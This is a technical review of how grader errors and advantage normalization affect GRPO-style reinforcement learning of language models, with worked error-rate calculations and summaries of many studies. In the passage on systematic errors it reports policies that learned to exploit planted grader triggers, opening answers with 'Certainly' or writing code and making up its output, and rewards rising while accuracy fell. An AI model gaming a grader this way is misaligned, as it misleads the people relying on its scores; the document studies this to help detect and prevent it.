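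Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove in general that however extreme one reward becomes, its advantage never exceeds √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for a group of eight. The advantages of all the other answers converge on −1/√(G − 1), or −0.38, so the differences between them vanish. An extreme low score reverses the signs, giving the answer with that score nearly −2.65 and every other answer, good or bad, about +0.38. The division therefore limits the effect of one bad score but loses the information in the other seven. Outlier-resistant estimators try to limit that effect while keeping the information.

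### When an advantage changes sign

Smaller errors can also reverse the direction of an update. With right-or-wrong rewards, this happens to every wrongly graded rollout in a mixed group. A wrong answer that passes gets a positive advantage, and a correct answer that fails gets a negative one. The error also changes the advantages of the other rollouts in the group. If only one of eight answers is correct and the grader also passes a wrong one, the correct answer's advantage falls from +2.65 to +1.73.

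For continuous rewards, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate how often the sign survives. Let Δ be an answer's true distance from the group's mean reward, and let each score contain an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ_e. Subtracting the observed group mean also subtracts the average error, so the noise in the observed distance has variance σ_e²(1 − 1/G). The probability that the advantage has the correct sign is

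P(correct sign) = Φ( |Δ| / (σ_e · √(1 − 1/G)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Zheng and colleagues define the signal-to-noise ratio as the variance of the true rewards within the group divided by the variance of the errors, so both quantities are squared. For an answer one standard deviation from the mean, |Δ|/σ_e is the square root of this ratio. In a group of eight, the chance of a flipped sign is:

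| Signal-to-noise ratio | Answer one standard deviation from the mean | Answer half a standard deviation from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 35% |
| 1 | 14% | 30% |
| 2 | 7% | 22% |
| 4 | 2% | 14% |

Zheng and colleagues call their figures a best case. The figures cover only answers one standard deviation from the mean, but many answers lie closer to it, and judges' errors are neither normally distributed nor independent. To measure these errors, they rewrote each of 60 travel plans for groups of people in 55 ways that kept its content. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash with random sampling turned off, always gave the same score to the same text. Yet when the plans served eight people and were of medium or high quality, its scores for different wordings of the same plan had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.3 points on a ten-point scale. If the true quality of the plans in a training group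 varied by the same amount, the signal-to-noise ratio would be 1.

### Independent and shared errors in a batch

Averaging over the prompts in a batch reduces these errors only if they are independent. Suppose the error in each group's gradient has variance v along some direction, and the errors of any two groups have correlation ρ. The error of the average over N groups has variance

v · [ (1 − ρ)/N + ρ ]

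With 64 independent groups, the standard deviation falls to 12.5% of its value for one group. A correlation of only 0.05 between groups doubles that to 25%, and adding more prompts could not bring it below 22%.

Suppose a grader has a 5% false-positive rate. If the errors are random, each one reinforces a different wrong answer, and their effects largely cancel. Suppose instead that the grader passes any answer containing a certain phrase, and that 5% of answers contain it. On prompts that the policy always fails, 34% of groups still contain a false positive. But each of these groups makes the same phrase more probable, so the effects add up, and the false-positive rate rises as the phrase becomes more common.

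Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in a grader for decimal arithmetic. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the question or the answer's text. Random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format had the same effect, because the policy learned to avoid that format. When the grader passed every answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy learned to open with that word and stopped improving early, at 64.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under an error-free grader. When the trigger word was "python", the policy began to write code and make up the code's output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%. Gupta and Joshi, who report these figures, add that the damage tracked the advantage the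 trigger earned multiplied by how often the policy used it at the start. A trigger that worked only half the time earned too little advantage for the policy to adopt it.

With a third planted error, the grader accepted any answer close enough to the true value. By about step 50, it accepted nearly every wrong answer. Almost all rewards were then equal, and training stalled for lack of variance.

Errors can also be specific to one prompt. Some methods have no reference answers, so they reward answers that match the policy's most common one. *TRUER* (2026), a paper on correcting such rewards, gives an example with 32 answers, of which 18 agree on a wrong result, 10 are correct and 4 are wrong in other ways. The 18 matching answers each get an advantage of +0.88, and the 10 correct ones each get −1.13. Within this group, the grader passes 82% of wrong answers and no correct ones, so J is −0.82.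 Sampling more rollouts doesn't help, because it only makes the same wrong result more certain to be the most common.

Ordinary answer checkers also make errors that cluster by prompt. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight rollouts of the same prompt, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. Clustered errors can do less harm to the update than scattered ones. If a checker rejects every answer to a prompt, the group's rewards have no variance and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. If the same number of rejections were scattered over many groups whose answers were all correct, each of those groups would produce a noisy update.

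Errors tied to a prompt recur whenever the prompt does. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) contrasts such persistent errors in real unit tests with the usual experiments, which flip verdicts at random and choose new flips on each pass through the data. Persistent errors need not be harmful. Gupta and Joshi report that weak tests on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, raised the training reward by about 8 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2. The share of false positives did not grow over 800 steps, which suggests that the policy did not learn a general way to exploit the weak tests.

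### How an outlier batch moves the policy

A batch with an unusual average reward does not necessarily produce an unusual update. If the policy fails every rollout on all 64 prompts, the average reward and all the advantages are zero. A grading fault can lower the average reward by less but produce a larger update. Suppose the policy answers correctly 99% of the time. With an error-free grader, only about 5 of 64 groups have mixed rewards. If a fault makes the grader reject a random fifth of correct answers, the average reward falls from 0.99 to 0.79, but the number of mixed groups rises to about 54. Nearly all the new advantages reflect the fault, and the batch has far more influence than neighbouring batches.

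The update moves the weights along the batch's gradient, including its error, and the updated policy then generates the next batch. Later batches can correct the damage only where the reward still distinguishes better answers from worse ones. Optimisers such as Adam also average recent gradients, so part of the error carries over into later updates. With the common momentum setting of 0.9, a batch's gradient has a weight of 10% in the average on its own step, 9% on the next and 8.1% on the one after.

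Taking several gradient steps on the same batch repeats its error, so four small steps multiply both the signal and the random error of one step by four. Four small steps on four fresh batches also give four times the signal but only about twice the random error, because independent errors partly cancel.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, measured the effect of reusing each batch for several steps in a simulation small enough to have a known solution. The policy chose among four answers, each batch held 256 rollouts, and the clipping range was 0.8 to 1.2. They calculated the error by adding up the absolute differences between the trained policy's four probabilities and the exact ones. The largest error for any algorithm they tested was 0.008 with one step per batch, 0.025 with four and 0.074 with eight. Reuse shifted the policies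 towards their most probable answers. When they removed the sampling noise and kept four steps per batch, every run reached the exact solution, so the error came from fitting the noise in each batch rather than from reuse itself.

The worst cases, however, came from other algorithms, and the largest errors for GRPO were 0.005, 0.013 and 0.016. The simulation also had no grading errors, and a language model can fit a batch's noise in far more ways than the simulation's choice among four answers allows.

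### What clipping prevents

Clipping did little to stop this in the simulation. With eight steps per batch, it affected at most 2.9% of the samples. It acts on the probability ratio rather than the advantage, so it has no effect on the first step after sampling.

On later steps, clipping works in one direction only. Li and colleagues set out the cases for GSPO, a variant of GRPO with one ratio for the whole answer, and the same rule applies to single tokens in GRPO:

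| Advantage | Ratio above the range | Ratio below the range |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | No gradient | Gradient active |
| Negative | Gradient active, multiplied by the ratio | No gradient |

Clipping stops a false positive from raising a token's probability much further once it has risen by about 20%, and stops a false negative from lowering it much further after a similar fall. It does not limit a false negative's effect on tokens that have become more probable since sampling. If a token is three times as probable as when it was sampled, the push to lower its probability is three times as strong.

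The clipping limit also resets with each batch. A token whose probability starts at 5% and grows by a factor of 1.2 per batch passes 50% after 13 batches, so clipping slows a shared error but doesn't stop it. Rad and colleagues also conclude from their equations that, when steps are small, clipping doesn't change the average direction of learning, and a grader with a negative J still makes the policy worse.

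## Measuring grader errors and judging how much is tolerable

A grader that rejects 10% of correct answers at random mostly slows training, while one that passes any answer containing a certain word can ruin the policy. An engineer judging a grader therefore needs to know how often it rejects correct answers, how often it accepts wrong ones, and whether its errors follow a pattern. The engineer can estimate all three by reading a sample of graded rollouts.

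### Checking a sample by hand

The sample should come from the policy's own rollouts, because error rates on a fixed benchmark may not carry over to them. Reviewers label each answer as correct or wrong without seeing the grader's verdict. A stricter automatic grader is a poor substitute for this review. Gupta and Joshi report that the original MBPP tests pass 15.3% of the base-model programs that a longer test suite rejects, but on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong.

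It is efficient to draw equal numbers of passed and rejected answers, but the raw results then need reweighting. Suppose a run logs 10,000 graded rollouts around step 100, of which the grader passed 4,000 and rejected 6,000. Reviewers read 200 passes and 200 rejections, each from a different prompt. They find 10 wrong answers among the passes (5%) and 16 correct answers among the rejections (8%). Scaled up to the full log, 200 of the passes are wrong and 480 of the rejections are correct. The log therefore holds 200 + 5,520 wrong answers and 3,800 + 480 correct ones, which gives

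false-positive rate = 200 / 5,720 = 3.5%

false-negative rate = 480 / 4,280 = 11.2%

Using the raw 5% and 8% as the two rates would overstate the first and understate the second.

The confidence interval is easiest to calculate from the odds. Let a be the share of checked passes that are wrong, b the share of checked rejections that are correct, and n the number checked of each. The odds of a false positive are (passes / rejections) × a/(1 − b), and the standard error of their logarithm is approximately

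√( (1 − a)/(a·n) + b/((1 − b)·n) )

Here that is 0.31, so the 95% interval runs from the odds divided by 1.83 to the odds multiplied by 1.83. Converting the odds back to probabilities gives an interval of 1.9% to 6.2% for the false-positive rate. The same calculation with a and b swapped, and passes and rejections swapped, gives 7.3% to 16.8% for the false-negative rate. J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two estimated rates, is 0.85. Halving the width of the intervals takes about four times as many labels.

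This formula fails when reviewers find no errors. In that case, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, where n is the number of verdicts checked. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 100 verdicts from a model judge, found no mistakes, and concluded with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 3%. A false-positive rate of 3% would still put at least one false positive in 22% of groups of eight wrong answers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a paper on finding faults in graders before training, adds that a rate is undefined when its denominator is zero. If a sample contains no correct answers, the false-negative rate is unknown, not zero.

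### Repeating the check during training

The policy's answers change as it learns, and the grader's error rates can change with them. Suppose reviewers repeat the exercise at step 600:

| | Step 100 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers passed, out of 10,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Wrong answers among 200 checked passes | 10 | 12 |
| Correct answers among 200 checked rejections | 16 | 60 |
| False-positive rate (95% interval) | 3.5% (2–6%) | 25.5% (16–37%) |
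| False-negative rate (95% interval) | 11.2% (7–17%) | 7.4% (6–9%) |
| J | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The share of passed answers that are wrong has risen only from 5% to 6%. But the policy now gives far fewer wrong answers, and the grader passes a quarter of them.

Changes of this size do occur. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison, done without training, in which a model-based grader with no reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. In a training run that rewarded agreement with the policy's majority answer, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. Zhu and Kang likewise found that a policy earned 149% more reward when trained on wrong reference answers than on correct ones, because it already tended to give those wrong answers. A rising training reward therefore does not show that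 the grader still works.

Rad and colleagues advise estimating J early. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates, or J with an interval, at the start and end of training.

### Testing whether errors recur on the same prompts

Two graders with the same error rates can affect training differently if one errs at random and the other always fails on the same prompts. Checking pairs of answers to the same prompt helps to distinguish them. Suppose reviewers collect two correct answers to each of 200 prompts, and the grader rejects 11.2% of correct answers. If its errors are independent, it should reject both answers on about 200 × 0.112² = 2.5 prompts. If it rejects both on 12, the correlation between errors is

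(12/200 − 0.112²) / (0.112 × 0.888) = 0.48

Using only correct answers removes one misleading source of correlation, because a prompt that the policy never solves cannot produce false negatives. Checking the same prompts on the next pass through the data shows whether the errors persist.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this correlation on 24,998 groups of eight answers that a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave to mathematics problems. The correlation was 0.53, the figure Gupta and Joshi cite, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.56. The usual survey correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation. With eight answers and ρ = 0.53, the divisor is 4.71, so eight answers carry as much information about the grader's error rate as 1.7 independent ones. Labelling all eight answers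 from 50 prompts would take 400 labels but give only as much information as about 85 independent ones, which is why the worked example used a different prompt for each answer.

The correlation was close to zero for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. Errors that depend on the form of an answer are often easy to fix once someone has grouped them by form. On intervals and tuples, exact string matching agreed with human labels 64% of the time, and ignoring spacing and minor formatting raised agreement to 96%.

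Xin did not separate the effect of answer form from that of prompt difficulty. People also labelled only 5,556 of the roughly 200,000 answers, so the pooled correlation must depend mostly on an automatic standard of correctness. Switching between any two of four rule-based checkers changed the sign of an advantage in at most 0.83% of groups, so the choice of checker had little practical effect.

### Random errors in coding rewards

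Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added errors at known rates to coding rewards. They trained open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on 374 MBPP problems, with 16 rollouts per group and no KL penalty. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the share of tests that a program passes. They then scored the trained models on 90 other problems without added noise. Their four noise patterns reversed single test results, all the results of one rollout, one test's results across a whole group, or every result in a group. At a noise rate of 10%, the final scores were:

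| What the noise reversed | Qwen3 8B (runs) | GLM4 9B (runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
| Every result in a group | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |
| One test across a group | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
| All results of one rollout | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
| Single test results | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |

Reversing every reward in a group did the least harm, probably because the expected update keeps its direction as long as fewer than half of the groups are reversed. Reversal changes each reward r to 1 − r, which flips the sign of every advantage but keeps its size. If this happens to a group with probability p, the expected advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one. At p = 0.2, the expected update is 60% of its correct size.

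Reversing every reward in a group also leaves zero-variance groups with zero variance, because eight or sixteen equal rewards are still equal after the reversal. Reversing the rewards of single rollouts gives many of these groups variance that comes only from grader errors. With 16 rollouts and a 10% noise rate, 81% of these groups contain at least one reversed reward. Tolerance of whole-group noise is therefore weak evidence that training would tolerate the same rate of scattered errors.

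Plesner and colleagues tested higher rates mainly with whole-group noise. For Qwen3 8B, the average scores over two late evaluations were:

| Groups reversed | Score | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

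The intervals describe variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, and at 20% noise they include a loss of almost 3 points. A smaller test on graduate-level science questions found no loss at 5% or 30% noise, but it used only one run at each rate.

The noise in this experiment is easier to tolerate because the training code drew new errors each time a problem came up, and each problem came up about 33 times over 260 rounds of 48 problems. The chance that a problem receives more reversed verdicts than correct ones is below 1 in 10,000 at 20% noise and about 12% at 40%.

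The noise also did not affect the −0.25 penalty for answers without a code block. The untrained model scored only 0.487, partly because many of its answers were cut off before reaching any code. An unknown part of the 40-point gain from training may therefore come from learning to finish answers in the right format, which the noise did not obstruct.

The results were less reassuring when Plesner and colleagues tested more realistic errors by replacing the unit tests with model judges. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B finished at 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores continued to rise. Both judges passed more than 90% of correct programs, so a low false-negative rate did not prevent the decline. Each judge was used in only one run, and the experiment does not show which property of the smaller judge caused the decline.

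### Wrong reference answers

Zhu and Kang studied errors that stay the same each time a prompt comes up. An earlier study had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using the model's own incorrect answers as the reference answers, and the trained model scored within 5 points of normal training on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang read 20 of these supposedly incorrect answers and found that 8 were correct. They then used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, and compared the labels with these lists using a symbolic checker and a model judge. Based on this comparison, they removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems.

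If the true share of correct labels were 16.4%, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct labels only about 1% of the time. Some correct labels may therefore have remained, although the check of 100 verdicts suggests there were few.

Training on the filtered data, with 64 prompts per batch and 16 rollouts per prompt, left the model 9.0 points behind a normally trained model on MATH-500, 10.0 behind on the AIME mathematics competition and 8.5 behind on the AMC competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The average drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

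That is roughly one point for every 10% of labels. At this rate, the correct labels in the original data would add about 1.5 points, so they probably account for only part of the difference between the earlier and new results.

Real annotation errors also caused large losses. Zhu and Kang found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 training examples (62%) from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries. Five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones. Part of this loss may come from having fewer usable examples. A run on only the 228 examples that needed no correction would have separated this effect from the harm done by wrong labels.

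### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies barely disagree at low error rates, although their titles suggest otherwise. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels, which is within the interval that Plesner and colleagues give for 10% noise. The large losses come from datasets in which 62% or 100% of the labels were wrong. At those rates, J would be negative even if the labels were reversed at random.

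Plesner and colleagues controlled exactly which verdicts they reversed, so contamination by correct labels does not explain the difference between these two studies. Such contamination does matter in Zhu and Kang's separate dispute with the earlier work on wrong labels.

The choice of measure explains some of the disagreement between the studies. Zhu and Kang compared their results with a reward for format alone and found that training on wrong labels added nothing beyond format. Plesner and colleagues made no such comparison. The studies also differ on what happens when a model gets several attempts. In Plesner and colleagues' study, with 40% of groups reversed, the chance that a single program passed all its tests fell from 81% to 76%, but the chance that at least one of 16 passed stayed at 89%. In Zhu and Kang's study, wrong labels left the model up to 6.1 points worse than before training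 when it had more than one attempt.

Gupta and Joshi attribute the disagreement to different kinds of error, with random reversals in one study and wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes in the other. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the errors in BIRD came from human annotators.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) also offer evidence against it in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They labelled each problem with the most common answer in its group, so every wrong label was one of the model's own mistakes. They compared the resulting gradient with the one from correct labels on the same rollouts. Once they accounted for the limited number of prompts, the two gradients pointed in the same direction, within measurement error, across five models.

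The reason is that each wrong label pushes the weights in its own direction, while correct labels share one. A wrong label also has little influence on its own prompt. In batches of 64 or more prompts, over 99% of the change in the model's answers to any one prompt comes from the gradients of the others. As the batch grows, the size of the misdirected part of the update, relative to the correct update, approaches

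ε · (s_e / s_g) · √(ρ_e / ρ_g)

where ε is the share of prompts with wrong labels, s_e and s_g are the typical lengths of the error and of the correct gradient for one prompt, and ρ_e and ρ_g measure how closely the errors, and the correct gradients, align across prompts. If the errors do not align at all, ρ_e is zero and the misdirection vanishes, however common they are. Reversing up to 30% of verdicts at random left the direction intact. Reversing the same share by a single rule, which failed the longest correct answers and passed the shortest wrong ones, destroyed it.

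This result covers only single updates, and training on correct labels still led to better final performance on new problems. Wilson and colleagues also had to leave out groups whose answers were all right or all wrong, because the correct gradient for those groups is zero. A grading error in such a group produces an update when there should be none.

They expect errors to build up when training returns to the same prompts many times, which would make errors that stay fixed for each prompt more harmful than errors redrawn on each visit. The results of both studies fit this explanation, but neither study tested the same errors in both forms, so persistence is a plausible but unproven cause of the difference.

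### False positives against false negatives

Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, a paper mainly about encouraging varied answers, include a direct comparison of the two kinds of error. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO in groups of eight and injected one kind of error at a time. The average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, over three runs each, was:

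| Error rate | False negatives only | False positives only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.4 | 48.4 |
| 5% | 48.2 | 47.6 |
| 10% | 47.8 | 46.8 |

The runs without noise had a standard deviation of 0.46 points. If the noisy runs varied as much, a difference between two three-run averages would need to be about 1.0 point to be distinguishable from chance. The 1.6-point loss from 10% false positives exceeds that threshold, but the 0.6-point loss from false negatives does not. The two losses differ by 1.0 point, which is only about the threshold, so the evidence that false positives are worse is suggestive at best. It is consistent with the results of Rad and colleagues at much higher error rates.

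Plesner and colleagues tested 25 combinations of the rates at which a grader fails correct results and passes wrong ones, but their experiment cannot show which error is worse. For each group, their code chose at random whether to fail every correct result and, independently, whether to pass every wrong one. Doing either alone makes all the rewards in the group equal, and doing both reverses every advantage. Swapping the two rates therefore leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged. In an earlier version of the paper, Plesner and colleagues advised practitioners to prioritize a low rate of wrong passes, and Gupta and Joshi repeat that advice. In the revised version, Plesner and colleagues say that the experiment does not support a general preference.

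Which error does more harm should also depend on how hard the prompts are for the policy. A weak policy on hard prompts produces many groups in which every answer is wrong, and only false positives can distort the rewards in those groups, while a strong policy on easy prompts is more exposed to false negatives.

### Setting a limit for a particular run

No single error rate separates a usable grader from an unusable one. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. In another study, which used a KL penalty and no clipping, independent errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test, so the training set-up also matters. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's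 review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, which makes any general threshold doubtful for other model families.

They conclude that the structure of the errors determines whether training slows, stalls or collapses, and that the error rate determines how much performance is lost in each case. For random or prompt-specific errors, the measured losses at a 10% error rate are mostly between half a point and five points. If that is too much, better labels or a better grader can reduce the loss, and if the error rates are known, the advantages can be partly corrected. When the policy can learn to trigger the errors, the initial error rate is a poor guide to the eventual loss.

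In the worked example, the next thing to do at step 600 would be to read the 12 wrong answers that the grader passed. If most of them share a phrase or a format, the grader needs to be fixed before training continues, even though 94% of the answers it passes are correct. If they have nothing in common, a J of 0.67 suggests slower learning, and a larger sample would show whether the false-positive rate is closer to 16% or 37%.

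## Choosing what to divide advantages by

GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies the effect of a lone false positive. Dr. GRPO, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, omits this division, and several other algorithms use one standard deviation for the whole batch instead. The choice determines how much influence each prompt has on an update.

### Three rules applied to two groups

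Each rule starts by subtracting the group's mean reward:

- GRPO: A_i = (r_i − mean_group) / std_group
- Dr. GRPO: A_i = r_i − mean_group
- Batch divisor: A_i = (r_i − mean_group) / std_batch

Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, use a batch divisor and cite REINFORCE++, another algorithm from 2025, as a precedent. Their own algorithm, SPO, samples only one rollout per prompt. It has no group mean to subtract, so it uses a running estimate of the prompt's success rate. (Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's division by answer length, which is a separate change.)

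Suppose a batch has two groups of eight answers, one with a single correct answer and one with four. The centred rewards have variances of 0.109 and 0.25, so the batch standard deviation is √((0.109 + 0.25)/2), or 0.424.

| Divisor | 1 of 8 correct: correct / wrong | 4 of 8 correct: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation | +2.65 / −0.38 | +1.00 / −1.00 |
| None | +0.88 / −0.13 | +0.50 / −0.50 |
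| Batch standard deviation | +2.06 / −0.29 | +1.18 / −1.18 |

Within a group, the three sets of advantages differ only by a constant factor, so every rule reinforces the same answers in the same proportions. The rules differ in how they weight groups relative to each other. The lone correct answer gets 2.65 times the advantage of a correct answer in the evenly split group with the group divisor, and 1.75 times with either alternative.

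Some implementations calculate the batch divisor from the raw rewards, so it also includes differences in difficulty between prompts and would rise to 0.46 here. Others use centred rewards, in which case zero-variance groups contribute only zeros and lower the divisor. When half the groups in a batch have no variance, the remaining advantages become √2 times as large, which makes up for part of the lost signal.

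### The group-standard-deviation identity

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* gives an exact formula for a group's update when rewards are 0 or 1. Let k of the G answers be correct, let σ = √(k(G − k))/G be the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and let s₊ and s₋ be the average ∇ log π terms of the correct and wrong answers. The GRPO update for the group, before any clipping or KL penalty, is

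g = σ · (s₊ − s₋)

Each of the k correct answers has an advantage of (1 − k/G)/σ, so together they contribute s₊ times (k/G)(1 − k/G)/σ to the group average. The wrong answers contribute s₋ with the same multiplier and a minus sign. Since (k/G)(1 − k/G) equals σ², the multiplier simplifies to σ. Without any division it is σ², and dividing by the batch standard deviation instead makes it σ²/std_batch.

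In the example, GRPO's multiplier is 0.33 for the group with one correct answer and 0.50 for the evenly split group, a ratio of 66%. Under the other two rules, the ratio is 44%. Dividing by the group's standard deviation therefore gives the lopsided group 1.5 times as much relative influence, even if its one passing answer is a false positive.

The paper interprets σ as the size of the update. That is correct in its simulations, where s₊ − s₋ always equals 1, but in a language model s₊ − s₋ has a random part, which is larger when one of the averages rests on a single answer. If the ∇ log π terms vary independently, the random part has a typical length proportional to 1/(σ√G). Multiplying by σ leaves 1/√G, regardless of k. Every mixed group therefore adds about the same amount of sampling noise to a GRPO update, even when its useful signal is small. Without the division by σ, the noise shrinks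 along with σ.

### What each rule optimises

Let p be the policy's success rate on a prompt. Dr. GRPO follows the gradient of p itself, so it maximises the average success rate over prompts. The batch divisor has the same objective, because it scales all prompts in a batch equally, although its step size varies from batch to batch. In a very large group, GRPO divides the gradient of p by √(p(1 − p)), and the result is the gradient of

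2 · arcsin(√p)

This function is steep near 0 and 1, so raising a prompt's success rate from 1% to 2% adds about four times as much to the objective as raising it from 50% to 51%.

*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) shows that dividing advantages by each group's standard deviation changes the direction of the combined update. With groups of 16, GRPO multiplies the gradient of a prompt with a 5% success rate by 3.16 and that of a prompt with a 50% success rate by 1.87. If the two gradients are equally long and perpendicular, this turns the combined update by 14 degrees. Changing the learning rate can't correct this because it only changes the update's length.

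The imbalance is smaller with small groups, because most groups for a very hard prompt contain no correct answer and contribute nothing. The 5% prompt has 2.3 times the weight of the 50% prompt in the large-group limit, 1.7 times with groups of 16, and 1.3 times with groups of eight. With groups of eight, no prompt, however hard, has more than 1.43 times the weight of a 50% prompt.

*Three Operations on One Number* estimates the effect of dividing by σ on a real mix of difficulties, using the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B on 215,608 mathematics problems from the Big-Math dataset. For very large groups, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time contribute 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulated run with groups of eight, the division raised their share only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

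Extra weight on hard prompts can be useful. In the same simulation of 6,000 prompts, GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter to 99%, while Dr. GRPO raised it to 88%. Part of that gap may come from GRPO's larger steps, because σ is at most 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every advantage. Each simulated prompt also had its own parameter, so learning one prompt could not interfere with another.

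### Discarding zero-variance groups

DAPO keeps GRPO's divisor but discards zero-variance groups, then samples more groups until the batch is full. If the replacements come from new prompts, filtering makes updates larger on average and less noisy without changing their expected direction.

Replacing groups that have no variance requires extra generation. On Big-Math, *Three Operations on One Number* calculates that 44% of groups of eight would have no variance, so the policy would have to generate 1.8 groups for every one it kept. On about 11% of the problems, all 64 attempts had the same result, and larger groups would be unlikely to help with those. The amount of extra generation can also grow during training. In a GRPO run with an 8-billion-parameter model, Xu and Ding saw the share of rollouts in zero-variance groups grow from about 60% to over 80%. At those rates, filling a batch would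 take 2.5 to 5 times as many groups.

Another version of the filter keeps sampling the same prompt until it has both a right and a wrong answer. For a prompt with success rate p, Xu and Ding calculate the expected number of rollouts as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, which is 3 when p is 50%, about 10 when it is 10% and about 100 when it is 1%. This version does change the balance between prompts, because even a very hard prompt contributes fully to every batch in which it appears. SPO avoids the wasted rollouts by choosing prompts before generating anything, sampling each with a probability that depends on the estimated standard deviation of its rewards, plus a small constant that keeps every prompt in use.

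### Group division as an adaptive step size

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed defence of GRPO's divisor. Gradient ascent can safely take longer steps where the objective has little curvature, meaning its gradient changes slowly. If the curvature is at most L, a step size of 1/L is a standard choice. Ge and colleagues prove that the curvature of a prompt's success rate p is at most a constant times p(1 − p), the variance of its rewards.

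A policy with one parameter θ and success rate p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) shows the connection. The slope of p is p(1 − p) and its curvature is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). Both are close to zero when the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails, so a longer step is safe there. But the variance is only an upper limit on the curvature. In this example, the curvature is zero at p = 0.5, where the variance is highest.

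This argument seems to call for dividing by the variance, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The difference arises because a step can move the policy to where the curvature is greater. Over the distance of one GRPO step, the proven limit on curvature is proportional to the standard deviation.

From these limits, Ge and colleagues derive guarantees on how fast the gradient shrinks towards zero. The guarantee for GRPO is better than the one for undivided advantages if

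2.5 × (average standard deviation over prompts and steps) < 1

so the average must be below 0.4. The left-hand side fell to 0.28 by the end of training on easy grade-school problems and to 0.45 on harder ones. It was also below 1 early in training, when dividing made no visible difference, so the condition is not enough to predict a gain.

The proof assumes that each question has one correct answer, that the grader is never wrong, and that the policy is a simple model with fixed features for every answer. It also assumes that gradients and standard deviations are exact and that training on one prompt does not affect any other. Measurements on a 1.5-billion-parameter model support some of this. An approximate measure of a prompt's curvature correlated at 0.41 with its reward variance at the same point in training. The gradients of different prompts were nearly perpendicular at the start but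 became more aligned during training.

For noisy rewards, the assumption of exact gradients matters most. A longer step on a low-variance prompt does no harm if the gradient is exact, but if the gradient is estimated from eight rollouts, the longer step also enlarges the error. *RAGEN-2* showed that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts whose small variance is mostly noise.

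Ge and colleagues also propose a variant, IS-GRPO, that keeps the adaptive steps without the unequal prompt weights. It samples prompts with probability proportional to their reward standard deviation, then divides the advantages by that standard deviation as usual. The two factors cancel on average, so the expected update points in the direction that raises the average success rate. The method also doesn't need to assume that prompts do not affect each other. In practice the cancellation is only approximate, because the algorithm estimates each standard deviation from past rollouts.

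### Three phases of training

Ge and colleagues compared the three divisors on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and groups of eight. All three performed alike for the first 100 iterations. Many groups had no variance, and the prompts that did produce an update had similar success rates, so their standard deviations were nearly equal.

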